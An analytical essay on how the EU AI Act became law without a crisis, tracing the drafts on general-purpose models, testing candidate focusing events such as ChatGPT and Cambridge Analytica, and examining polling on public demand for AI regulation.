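# The EU AI Act as a law passed without an AI crisis

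## How the AI Act became law, 2021 to 2024

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans some uses of the technology, puts strict duties on others, and sets rules for the makers of the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force on 1 August 2024. The Act had no obvious disaster behind it, although students of regulation often say that major safety laws need one. Governments signed the first international convention on safety at sea, for example, two years after the Titanic sank in 1912. Nor was the EU catching up with binding laws elsewhere. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators around the world mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose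 AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe the law as a shift from reactive to proactive governance. It is a puzzle why 27 governments and a large majority of the European Parliament agreed to it without a crisis.

### How the EU makes a law

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, where national ministers sit, then amend the proposal and must eventually adopt the same text. National governments take turns holding the Council's presidency for six months, and the government holding it writes the compromise drafts. Once the ministers agree on a position, called a general approach, the Council can open talks with Parliament as soon as Parliament has its own position, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

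Those talks are the trilogues, closed negotiations in which the three institutions try to agree on one text. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2024) calls them "informal contacts". The term is a little misleading, because the public votes that follow normally confirm a text the negotiators have already settled.

Civil servants do much of the work. In the second half of 2021, a Council working party on telecommunications met eight times on the AI proposal before the presidency offered a partial rewrite. Eighteen member states sent written comments on the first 29 articles (Council of the EU, *Progress report*, 2021).

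### How the Act sorts AI

The Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for, with four levels of risk. The top level covers prohibited practices, including social scoring, AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and building facial recognition databases by scraping images from the internet. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its annual turnover.

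High-risk systems are the tier below banned ones. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, or if it is used in an area the Act lists, such as hiring, education, credit, policing or border control. Parliament and Council each added a provision under which a system in a listed area can be exempt if it poses no significant risk. A third group of systems is subject only to transparency duties. For example, people who publish deepfakes must label them. The Act imposes no specific duties on other systems.

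A program that ranks job applicants by their CVs and a spam filter may be technically similar, since both sort text. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, uses this pair to explain the Act's logic: the hiring tool could create significant risks and the spam filter could not.

The CV screener is therefore high-risk. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release, such a system must assess and reduce risks, keep logs of its use, be transparent and accurate, and ensure human oversight. A rejected applicant can complain to the authorities and ask for an explanation of the decision. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* gives the spam filter as an example of minimal risk, and its maker only has to obey other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation. If the company adapted the spam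 filter to sort job applications, the high-risk duties would apply, even though the underlying software might barely change.

### Dates and votes

The formal legislative process took a little over three years. Only its first step, the proposal, came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. K&L Gates' *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) gives the count for Parliament's first vote.

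| Date | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its general approach | Unanimous |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position | 499 to 28, 93 abstentions |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a provisional deal | |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament passes the Act | 523 to 46, 49 abstentions |
| 21 May 2024 | Council adopts the Act | |
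| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | |

The first of five trilogues took place on the day of Parliament's June vote. Over the summer and autumn, the negotiators settled the easier parts, including the method for deciding which systems count as high-risk. They left the hardest matters for last: police use of AI, the list of bans, and general-purpose models. Gstrein and colleagues judge that law enforcement caused even more controversy than the models did.

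The negotiators had agreed to phase in the duties after the Act entered into force. The bans would apply after six months, the rules for general-purpose AI after 12, most of the rest after 24, and the rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products after 36. A later law pushed back the high-risk dates.

### General-purpose models before ChatGPT

Sorting AI by use left a gap for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. Nobody can tell in advance whether such a model belongs with the CV screener or the spam filter. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compare the attempt to cover these systems to fitting a square peg into a round hole. The April 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose AI.

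Outsiders noticed the gap within four months. The Commission took public comments until 6 August 2021 and received 304, by JD Supra's count. One came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, whose *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) is dated 4 August. Uuk, who heads the institute's European policy work and so has a stake in the story, recalls that it warned of this gap.

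Academic researchers independently raised the same problem. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, considered a firm that adapts a general language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 for decisions in law or healthcare. The proposal left it unclear whether the firm or the model's original developer had to meet the high-risk requirements, and the researchers expected this ambiguity to create loopholes. They urged the Commission to address the problem "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market".

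The Council first proposed leaving general-purpose systems out of the Act. On 29 November 2021, a year and a day before ChatGPT's release, the Slovenian presidency circulated the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021). Under its new Article 52a, selling or using a general-purpose system would not by itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. A company that gave the system a high-risk purpose would become its "provider", the party responsible for compliance. The presidency reasoned that the original developer might have little or no influence over whether the finished product complied. Uuk fairly calls this draft the earliest hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, though the treatment it proposed was an exemption.

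France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed the approach. Its draft of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), deleted Article 52a. Developers of general-purpose systems that might be used as high-risk systems, or as components of them, would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements: risk management, data quality, technical documentation, information for users, accuracy and cybersecurity. They would also check their own compliance, keep the paperwork for ten years and help the companies that built on their systems.

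The French text also made two large exemptions from these obligations. One covered small and medium-sized firms. The other covered any developer that ruled out every high-risk use in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

The Future of Life Institute argued for putting duties on developers in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), published the same month. Drawing on a paper by ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, it said an exemption would leave the whole burden of compliance with the firms that build on the models, many of them small, and that some might find compliance technically impossible. It also warned that a flaw such as the anti-Muslim bias researchers had found in one general-purpose system could pass into hundreds of products. The institute wanted outside assessors to check each system before it went on sale,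 which was more than France was offering.

The Czech presidency, which followed, kept a separate title on general-purpose systems in its draft for a meeting on 29 September (Council of the EU, 2022). In October, ten civil society groups signed a letter asking for duties that would bind developers in advance (Open Future, *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI*, 2022). All of these texts, from the warnings of August 2021 to the letter of October 2022, predate ChatGPT.

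### The same rules after ChatGPT

The Council adopted its general approach six days after the release. It was softer on general-purpose systems than the French draft. The high-risk rules would no longer apply directly to these systems, as Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022) explains. The Commission would decide later, in secondary legislation and after an impact assessment, how to adapt them. Earlier Czech compromise drafts already contained this wording, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, so it was not a response to the new chatbot.

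Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, more than six months after the release, and it went much further. Its new Article 28b covered "foundation models", large models that developers train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* describes the resulting tiers. Foundation models did not count as high-risk by default, but their developers had their own duties, and developers of generative models, which produce things like text and images, had additional duties.

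So the Council and Parliament entered the trilogues wanting to regulate different things. The Council wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that might serve a high-risk purpose, and to leave the details to the Commission. Parliament wanted to regulate the model itself, before anyone built it into a product, and to write the requirements into the law. The Spanish presidency compared the two positions in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note of 28 November for the member states' ambassadors, and concluded that both sides seemed to have the same concerns.

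By then France, Germany and Italy had come out against binding rules for the models. Their joint paper, described in a Reuters report carried by Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which describe a model's capabilities and limits, and would at first face no sanctions. The three governments argued that the Act should cover only applications of AI, because the risk lies in how people apply the technology and not in the technology itself. This was the Commission's original principle, but it was a change of direction for France, whose own draft eighteen months earlier had put legal duties on the developers of general-purpose systems.

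Spain's compromise kept legal duties on models but made them, in the presidency's words, "very limited". It divided models into two levels. A model would be classed as having systemic risk if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

The last trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December, and Agence Europe reported that the negotiators had settled the question of models within the first 22 hours. They kept the two levels. They also cut the computing threshold tenfold, to 10^25, which was still higher than Parliament had first wanted, according to the Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024). Spain's draft had required every developer to evaluate its models, but the negotiators limited that duty to the upper level.

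France held out for two more months over the threshold, which it thought too low, and over the duty to disclose training content. It gave way on 2 February 2024, when the ambassadors approved the text unanimously, as Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) records.

### What model developers now owe

The final Act puts four basic duties on the provider of any general-purpose model:

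- to keep technical documentation and show it to the authorities on request;
- to give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- to publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence need only the copyright policy and the summary. Gstrein and colleagues mention rumours during the talks that this exception was meant to favour European firms such as the French start-up Mistral AI.

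The second level covers models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. Their providers have all four basic duties, even if the models are open-source. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against cyberattack, and evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave).

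A model is presumed to pose systemic risk when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. The Act uses computation as a proxy for capability partly because a model's full capabilities may become clear only once it is on the market and in use, according to the recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. The provider must notify the Commission when its model qualifies. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of parameters, its training data or its business users, and it must adjust the threshold as the technology changes.

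Gstrein and colleagues find the general criteria vague and the number "overly precise". They suspect that at some point the legislators stopped considering technical details and simply gave the authorities enough to start investigating the biggest models. There is some support for this, since the number changed by a factor of ten in the last days of bargaining. But the Commission can change the number without a new law, which makes it easier to correct.

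The AI Office, a new body inside the Commission, supervises these rules, while national authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice. This gives the codes of conduct favoured by the three objecting governments a place in the law, but backs them with binding duties. The model rules have applied since 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

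## Whether the Act had a focusing event, and what drove it instead

ChatGPT was released too late to explain why the EU proposed the AI Act, but it may explain some of the final law's contents. Earlier scandals over data and algorithms might explain some of the rest. Political scientists define fairly precisely the kind of event that pushes a law forward, so it is possible to test whether ChatGPT or the scandals qualify.

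### Focusing events and policy windows

The term "focusing event" comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who interviewed people working on US health and transport policy for a 1984 book. He concluded that statistics alone often fail to get officials' attention, and that a problem may need a push. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) quotes Kingdon's list of three kinds of push: a crisis or disaster, "a powerful symbol that catches on", and the personal experience of a policymaker.

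Thomas Birkland studies the politics of disasters and finds this list too broad. Symbols and personal experiences have no definite time and place, so it is hard to measure them and then look for their effects. His own, narrower definition dates from 1997. It remains the gold standard in disaster research according to DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, though Birkland is himself one of the colleagues. A potential focusing event is one that:

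- is sudden;
- is relatively rare;
- does harm, or reveals that harm could follow;
- concentrates that harm on a particular place or community;
- becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time.

Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can predict how much attention they will attract. He looks for effects over the following two years, though he accepts that some take longer. He excludes events that people in the debate can plan to their own advantage, such as protest rallies.

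DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was a crisis but not a focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic and the disease spread over months and across the world. They also distinguish events from indicators, which are statistics and other measures that slowly build up evidence of a problem. The distinction is not sharp, because indicators that worsen very fast, as case numbers did in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, can affect a legislature much as a sudden disaster does.

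Kingdon's other idea is the policy window. He pictured three separate streams: problems competing for attention, solutions that specialists develop, and politics, which includes the public mood and the make-up of the government. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes a policy window as a short period in which someone can join the three. A disaster can open a window, but so can a worsening indicator or a change of leadership. This means a law can have a policy window without a focusing event.

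### The candidates

Commentators could plausibly link five events to the Act. On a reasonable reading of Birkland's criteria, they compare like this:

| Candidate | Sudden | Rare | Harmful or alarming | Harm concentrated | Known to all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, March 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clearview AI, January 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
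| Dutch benefits scandal, to January 2021 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Open letters, March and May 2023 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |

An event that drove the Act should meet the criteria, and it should also have left some trace in the Act's text at a time consistent with its influence.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal best fits the criteria for a focusing event. In March 2018 journalists revealed that the British consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent and used it for political profiling. But the Commission's proposal came three years later and did not list election-related AI as high-risk, so the scandal is very unlikely to have inspired it. Parliament added systems meant to influence how people vote to the high-risk list in June 2023, and the final Act kept them. The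 scandal may well have prompted that addition.

Clearview AI, an American company, left the clearest mark on the Act. It had copied billions of photographs from the internet and sold police forces a tool for matching faces against them. The Act now bans building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping, which is close to what Clearview did. Parliament added this ban too, in 2023. The Commission had been interested in facial recognition before the Clearview story broke. A draft policy paper that leaked a few days earlier had floated a temporary ban on the technology in public places, but the Commission dropped the idea before publishing the paper.

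The Dutch scandal is harder to judge. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded large repayments from many of them. It had used a risk-scoring system that took nationality into account. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the Act. The proposal's high-risk list included systems that authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, which fits the Dutch case well. But welfare would probably appear on any list of sensitive public uses of AI, and the Commission had settled on regulating by risk a year earlier. Journalists, lawyers and members of the Dutch parliament also uncovered the affair over several years, so it was not a sudden event.

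The open letters came while Parliament was finishing its position. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Members working on the Act answered the March letter with one of their own, and speakers raised the letters in Parliament's debate in June. But their timing makes the letters an unlikely cause. Parliament's lead negotiators had already circulated duties for general-purpose AI in mid-March, and the responsible committees approved the foundation model rules on 11 May, before the extinction statement appeared. The letters were also planned to persuade, much like Birkland's protest rally, and one came from an organisation that had been lobbying on the Act since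 2021.

### What ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT's release was sudden, and policymakers and the public learned of it at about the same time. People worried about cheating, false information and privacy, and Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked the service in spring 2023, but no particular place or group suffered an obvious harm.

ChatGPT fits better with Kingdon's "powerful symbol". His example was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for expensive machines pushing up the cost of medicine. Kingdon thought that such symbols mostly reinforce "something already taking place" and catch on because people already vaguely sense the problem. Birkland wants to drop symbols from the definition of a focusing event, while Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, counts technical advances, and even games, as focusing events. So whether the Act had a focusing event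 depends partly on the definition. ChatGPT clearly qualifies under Schiff's but probably not under Birkland's.

The drafts are better evidence of ChatGPT's effect. The French draft already covered general-purpose AI six months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT cannot be the reason the Act covers it at all. But duties on the model itself, whatever its use, entered the legislative texts only with Parliament's 2023 position. ChatGPT probably explains much of that change, though this is impossible to confirm because Parliament had no settled position before the release to compare with the later one.

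The release also strengthened the opposition. The boom that followed brought new European developers that stood to lose from regulation, including Mistral AI, founded in spring 2023, and by the autumn France was arguing against binding rules for models. This mixed result is consistent with Birkland's later view that focusing events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but do not create new policies by themselves.

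### What drove the 2021 proposal

*The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform* (Justo-Hanani, 2022) identifies three drivers of the proposal: economic competition, the EU's institutions, and the preferences of member states and industry. The study covers 2017 to 2021 and uses process tracing, a method that reconstructs a sequence of decisions and checks at each step whether the evidence fits a suspected cause.

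Economic competition was a motive from the start. In October 2017 the heads of government asked the Commission for a European approach to AI, when many of them feared falling behind the United States and China. The Commission's strategy of April 2018 dealt with investment as well as ethics. Common rules also had a commercial purpose, since companies could follow one EU law instead of 27 national ones. Justo-Hanani treats this link between regulating risk and building a single digital market as central to the case.

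The Commission's role shows the influence of institutions. In June 2018 it appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people from companies, universities and civil society, who published voluntary ethics guidelines the following April. In July 2019, Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days as Commission president. She needed Parliament's approval for the job, and won it by nine votes. Within the 100 days, in February 2020, the Commission instead published a White Paper, a document that sets out policy options for public comment. It proposed binding requirements for high-risk AI. More than 1,200 people and organisations responded, and the Commission published its draft law in April 2021.

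In Kingdon's terms, von der Leyen's arrival as Commission president opened a policy window in the politics stream. The solution was already well advanced, and she needed a programme. Such windows are more predictable than disasters, because a new Commission takes office every five years.

Member states supplied ideas as well as pressure. In October 2019 Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a federal expert body, recommended sorting algorithmic systems into five levels by their potential for harm, with no special rules at the bottom and a ban at the top, and asked for an EU regulation to put this into effect. The Act's four levels look a lot like the German scheme. Other governments were more cautious. In October 2020, 14 of them, including France, signed a paper that favoured voluntary measures and a narrow definition of high-risk AI. Many companies also wanted that category kept small, though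 a single European rulebook suited them.

The record of these years is good evidence that officials and experts had developed the main parts of the law before any of the later shocks. It is weaker evidence of how much each driver mattered, because all three were present throughout and pushed in roughly the same direction. A single case cannot show whether the proposal would have appeared without one of them. Regine Paul of the University of Bergen studied the same question through policy documents and interviews with experts, according to UiB's *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU's landmark AI Act*. Her article's subtitle includes the phrase "the fashioning of a competitive common AI market", which suggests that she too sees the economic motive as a major driver.

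### The argument about technocratic lawmaking

Technocratic lawmaking is lawmaking whose agenda and content come mainly from officials and experts and not from public demand. The Act seems to show that it can work without a focusing event. Written out, the argument is:

1. The AI Act is a binding and broad law.
2. No focusing event preceded it.
3. Officials and experts carried it.
4. So technocratic lawmaking can produce a binding and broad law without a focusing event.

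Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Legislators passed the Act, and it applies in 27 countries and across most of the economy, with large fines. There are reasons to doubt how much it will achieve, since most AI systems have no specific duties under it and a later law postponed the high-risk rules.

Premise 2 holds well for the core of the Act, which consists of the bans, the high-risk list and the duties attached to it. No candidate focusing event before April 2021 both meets Birkland's criteria and explains the proposal. ChatGPT's release doesn't explain the core either, because the national governments agreed to it unanimously only six days later, based on drafts they had been negotiating for over a year.

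The Act can be linked to earlier crises in other industries. It borrows much of its regulatory structure from EU product-safety law, and the EU had tightened part of that law, the rules on medical devices, after a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. But nearly every new law borrows from an older one that followed some accident, so if these earlier crises count, the claim that laws need a crisis becomes almost impossible to test.

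Premise 2 is much weaker for the general-purpose model rules. They had begun to take shape before ChatGPT, but their final form came after it and probably because of it. The 2021 core, without the model rules, is therefore a better example of lawmaking without a focusing event.

Premise 3 also needs qualifying. Officials and experts set the agenda and wrote the first text, but von der Leyen is a politician, and Parliament had formally asked for binding rules in October 2020. Elected members later added the scraping ban and the duties on models, and national governments fought over police use of AI until the last night of talks. Not all the experts were independent, either. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the High-Level Expert Group, complained that industry had too much influence in it and that the group had removed its "red lines", the uses of AI it would have called unacceptable.

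"Carried it" is true of the period up to April 2021 and only partly true afterwards. The premise can still hold, because lawmaking is technocratic when the impulse does not come from the public, and politicians can act without public pressure just as officials can. The premise would fail if these politicians were responding to strong demand from voters, which only polling can show.

### How far one case goes

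If the premises hold for the core, this one case is enough to refute the claim that a binding and broad AI law always needs a crisis.

One can infer almost nothing from the same case about how often lawmaking without a crisis succeeds. Estimating that would require counting all the attempts, including proposals abandoned in a ministry or committee, whereas people study the AI Act because it passed. The case also doesn't refute the more modest claim that a crisis makes a law more likely, faster to pass or stricter. Crises have a mixed record of producing legislation. DeLeo and colleagues note that the Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, whereas school shootings attract enormous attention but seldom change the law.

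Several features of the EU made the Act easier to pass. The Commission has the sole right to propose laws, and its officials can work on one for years without facing an election. Most of the Act rests on the EU's power to harmonise the single market, which gives no single government a veto in the Council. Many of the companies with the most to lose were American, which probably made European politicians more willing to accept the cost to those companies.

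The history of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, suggests that these features may do more to get a law proposed than to get it passed. The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, again with no focusing event. Heavy lobbying followed, and members of Parliament tabled almost 4,000 amendments. In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. This was a focusing event by any definition, and it weakened the position of the American companies lobbying against the bill. Parliament approved its version in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10. It also restored a clause restricting the transfer of data to foreign authorities, which the Commission had removed before publishing its proposal, and a version of that clause is in the final law.

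The AI Act and the GDPR have similar histories. Officials started both, and a shock partway through strengthened parts of each. ChatGPT arrived 19 months after the AI Act's proposal, when the governments had almost finished negotiating the law's core among themselves. They were still far from agreement on the GDPR when the Snowden story broke, and it is less clear that a strong law would have survived without that shock.

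In the United States, officials and experts also shaped the early agenda on AI without a disaster. Schiff analysed 63 federal strategy documents from 2016 to 2020. Nearly 96% of the focusing events they mention are economic, technical or geopolitical, and only ten documents refer to any protest, scandal or disaster. Although 57 of the 63 discuss ethics and almost all include calls for public participation, most of the concrete proposals rely on experts from government or industry. Schiff coded the documents alone, and most of them come from the executive branch, where scandals may get less attention than they do in Congress. Still, the US and the EU started from similar positions in 2020, when the EU had only a White Paper. The Commission could then turn its paper into a bill and put it before Parliament and the Council. American agencies had no such power over Congress, which passed no comparable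 law while the EU was negotiating its own.

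## What the polls showed, and how much the public cared

Polls show large majorities in favour of regulating AI, but this does not prove that voters demanded the Act. Polls can measure which side people take, how strongly they feel, and the issue's salience, which is how much it matters to them compared with other issues. A voter may sincerely want strict rules on AI and never think about them when choosing a party.

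Most polls on AI measure only which side people take, and a large majority can include many people who don't feel strongly. For example, in Eurobarometer's *Public opinion in the European Union* (2026), the spring edition of the EU's regular opinion survey, 80% of respondents were concerned about Europe's defence and security, but only 26% were "very concerned".

### The "careful management" question

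Since 2012, Eurobarometer interviewers have asked people four times whether they agree that robots, and later robots and AI, require careful management. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015) gives the first two results, and Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2024) gives the other two.

| Fieldwork | Technology in the question | Agree it needs careful management |
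|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Robots | 91% |
| December 2014 | Robots | 89% |
| March 2017 | Robots and AI | 88% |
| April to May 2024 | Robots and AI | 84% |

For the 2024 survey, interviewers spoke to 26,415 people in all 27 member states between 25 April and 22 May. The Council adopted the Act on 21 May, so the survey is a good measure of public opinion when the law passed.

The question is a poor measure of demand for a law, despite the impressive figures. "Careful management" could mean management by the manufacturer, the employer or the state. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and probably few people would oppose careful management. The subject also changed. In the early surveys, interviewers described a robot as a machine that helps with everyday tasks, such as a robot cleaner or a co-worker on a factory floor, which is very different from a program that ranks job applicants.

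Answers to the careful-management question also barely change with how people feel about the technology. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel combined three other questions, answered by 80,396 people in the 2012, 2014 and 2017 surveys, into a score from 0 to 9, where a higher score means a more favourable view of robots. The average fell from 6.20 to 5.79 in five years, a small but clear decline. Between 2017 and 2024, the share of people who thought the latest digital technologies were good for the economy fell by 13 percentage points, and the share who thought they were good for society fell by eight. If the careful-management question measured demand for regulation, this growing unease should have increased agreement, but agreement fell slightly. Most people probably agree with the phrase whatever they think of robots.

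Support looks much weaker in a question that mentioned government action. In November 2019, three months before the Commission's White Paper, only 51% of Eurobarometer respondents said public policy intervention was needed to ensure ethical uses of AI, according to the European Commission's *Shaping Europe's digital future* (2020). That is 37 points below the share who said in 2017 that AI needed careful management. The two questions are too different for an exact comparison, but many people who want AI managed carefully may not have a new law in mind.

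### Questions that mention a cost

More recent polls asked people to choose between regulation and something else they might value. In 2025, YouGov surveyed people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain. Depending on the country, 55% to 73% said it was more important for governments to regulate AI effectively, even if this slowed its development, while 11% to 20% preferred to let AI develop freely with less regulation. Earlier that year, at a summit in Paris, European leaders had called for less regulation and more investment, so they were moving away from the majority view.

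The Commission's 2026 survey on the Digital Decade, its programme of technology targets for 2030, offered a similar choice. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) gives the wording. Across the EU, 80% agreed that AI development "should be carefully regulated to ensure safety", even if developers faced some constraints, while 15% wanted as few restrictions as possible, even at some risk to safety.

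These results are better evidence than the careful-management series because respondents had to accept a drawback. They show that most Europeans prefer regulation to no regulation. But the drawback in the 2026 question falls on AI developers, a tiny part of the population, and neither survey offered a middle position, such as keeping the existing rules.

Support may shrink when people would have to pay. In the same 2026 survey, 85% wanted digital infrastructure under European control, but only 58% would switch to a European provider that cost slightly more. Eurobarometer respondents were also divided in spring 2026 on whether large online platforms did enough to remove harmful or illegal content, with 46% thinking they did and 48% thinking they did not.

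Campaign groups commissioned another YouGov poll in 2025, but it adds little to the evidence on the AI Act because it was about enforcement against Big Tech. Groups that want tougher enforcement also have an interest in how such questions are worded.

### How much people knew

People can hardly demand a law they have not heard of. *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues, 2023) reports an online survey of 4,006 people in eight EU countries, carried out in the first half of June 2021, less than two months after the Commission proposed the Act. Almost half of the respondents (49.5%) rated their own knowledge of AI as low or non-existent, and 29.8% said they had heard of the proposal, compared with 65.6% for the GDPR.

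Even 29.8% may be too high. Only 28.3% had heard of the EU's ethics guidelines for AI, which had been public for two years. It would be odd for a proposal a few weeks old to be better known than those guidelines, so some people were probably guessing. The sample was also better educated than the population as a whole, with 40% holding a university degree. People who volunteer for online panels are comfortable using the internet and probably more likely than average to follow technology news.

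The same respondents strongly supported legislation in principle. When asked what would increase their trust in AI, 76% rated national laws guaranteeing ethical standards as important. Yet national governments came second to last among the bodies they trusted to ensure that AI was beneficial. Scantamburlo and colleagues see a disconnect between citizens and public policy on AI, and the low awareness of the proposal supports their view.

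The public's worries match the Act's contents fairly well on hiring. Human resources was the least popular of the survey's ten areas for using AI, with 47.3% approval, and the Act treats hiring systems as high-risk. In 2024, 57% of Eurobarometer respondents took a negative view of using digital technologies to select job applicants, and 78% took a negative view of using them to fire workers automatically.

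About 67% of respondents approved of AI in law enforcement, level with environmental uses at the top of the list. Negotiators nevertheless spent some of their longest sessions on limiting police use of AI. People can approve of police AI and still want limits on it, but public pressure seems unlikely to be the reason lawmakers gave the subject so much attention.

Governments' positions did not follow public attitudes closely either. The French were among the most sceptical in both surveys that compared countries. Fewer than half approved of AI in 2021, and in 2025 YouGov found that 44% expected it to affect society negatively, while 31% expected a positive effect. A majority also put regulation before development. Yet the French government led the resistance to binding rules for general-purpose models in 2023.

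### Where AI ranks among public concerns

Pollsters usually measure salience by asking people to name the most important current issues. Eurobarometer interviewers do this twice a year, and respondents can choose up to two issues from a list. In the spring 2026 edition, with interviews from 12 March to 5 April, the issues respondents most often chose as facing the EU were the conflict in the Middle East (25%), the international situation (23%), Russia's invasion of Ukraine (20%) and rising prices (17%). At national level, they most often chose rising prices (36%).

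Neither list includes AI or digital policy. The closest item is threats to democracy, "for example through information manipulation", which 10% chose as an issue for the EU and 8% as an issue for their own country. Some of them may have been thinking of deepfakes, but the figures don't show how many.

Respondents can also name an issue that is not on the list, but only 1% did so when asked about their own country, according to the detailed tables in Eurobarometer (2026). The share who consider AI a leading issue could still be higher than 1%, because people who have just heard a list usually choose from it. The salience of AI among Europeans is therefore unknown. It is probably low, since the survey's designers would have good reason to add a subject that many people were raising.

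The European Commission made a much stronger claim in June 2026, when it announced in *2026 State of the Digital Decade report shows progress* (2026) that an overwhelming majority of Europeans "rank digital policy as a top EU priority". The Commission's *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (2026) gives the figure as 79%. "Rank" is probably the wrong word, because the figure appears to come from a question about digital policy alone, in which respondents did not have to put it ahead of health, prices or defence.

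People usually rate every issue as important when a survey lets them. In the 2025 edition of the same survey, 83% said it was important for public authorities to shape AI so that it respected people's rights and values, according to the Lisbon Council's *Public Authorities Priorities Related to Digital Technologies*, and 88% said the same of tackling fake news. More than 90% wanted urgent action to protect children online, according to the European Commission's *Children's protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026). These ratings are weak evidence of what people would put first, but as far as they go, they place AI behind other digital issues.

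Newspaper coverage offers another way to study attention. In *The Politicization of the EU's AI Act*, Crum sets out to compare reporting on the Act in four broadsheets: Germany's *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, France's *Le Figaro*, the Netherlands' *NRC* and *The Irish Times*. Crum looks at how much attention each paper gave the Act, which worries it raised and how it presented the conflict, and at whether a large national AI industry or an existing digital regulator can explain the differences. The comparison can show whether the Act became a subject of public argument, and whether it did so more in some countries than in others. It is less suited to measuring how much the whole population cared, because most people do not read a broadsheet.

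### Whether opinion explains the timing

The share of Europeans who wanted careful management stayed between 84% and 91% from 2012 to 2024, and was highest in 2012, nine years before the Commission proposed the Act. Over the same period, the EU went from having no AI policy to publishing voluntary guidelines and then passing a binding law. In 2026 it postponed part of that law, although 80% of Europeans still wanted careful regulation. Because public opinion changed so little, it cannot by itself explain when the EU acted, let alone why it passed a law and then postponed part of it.

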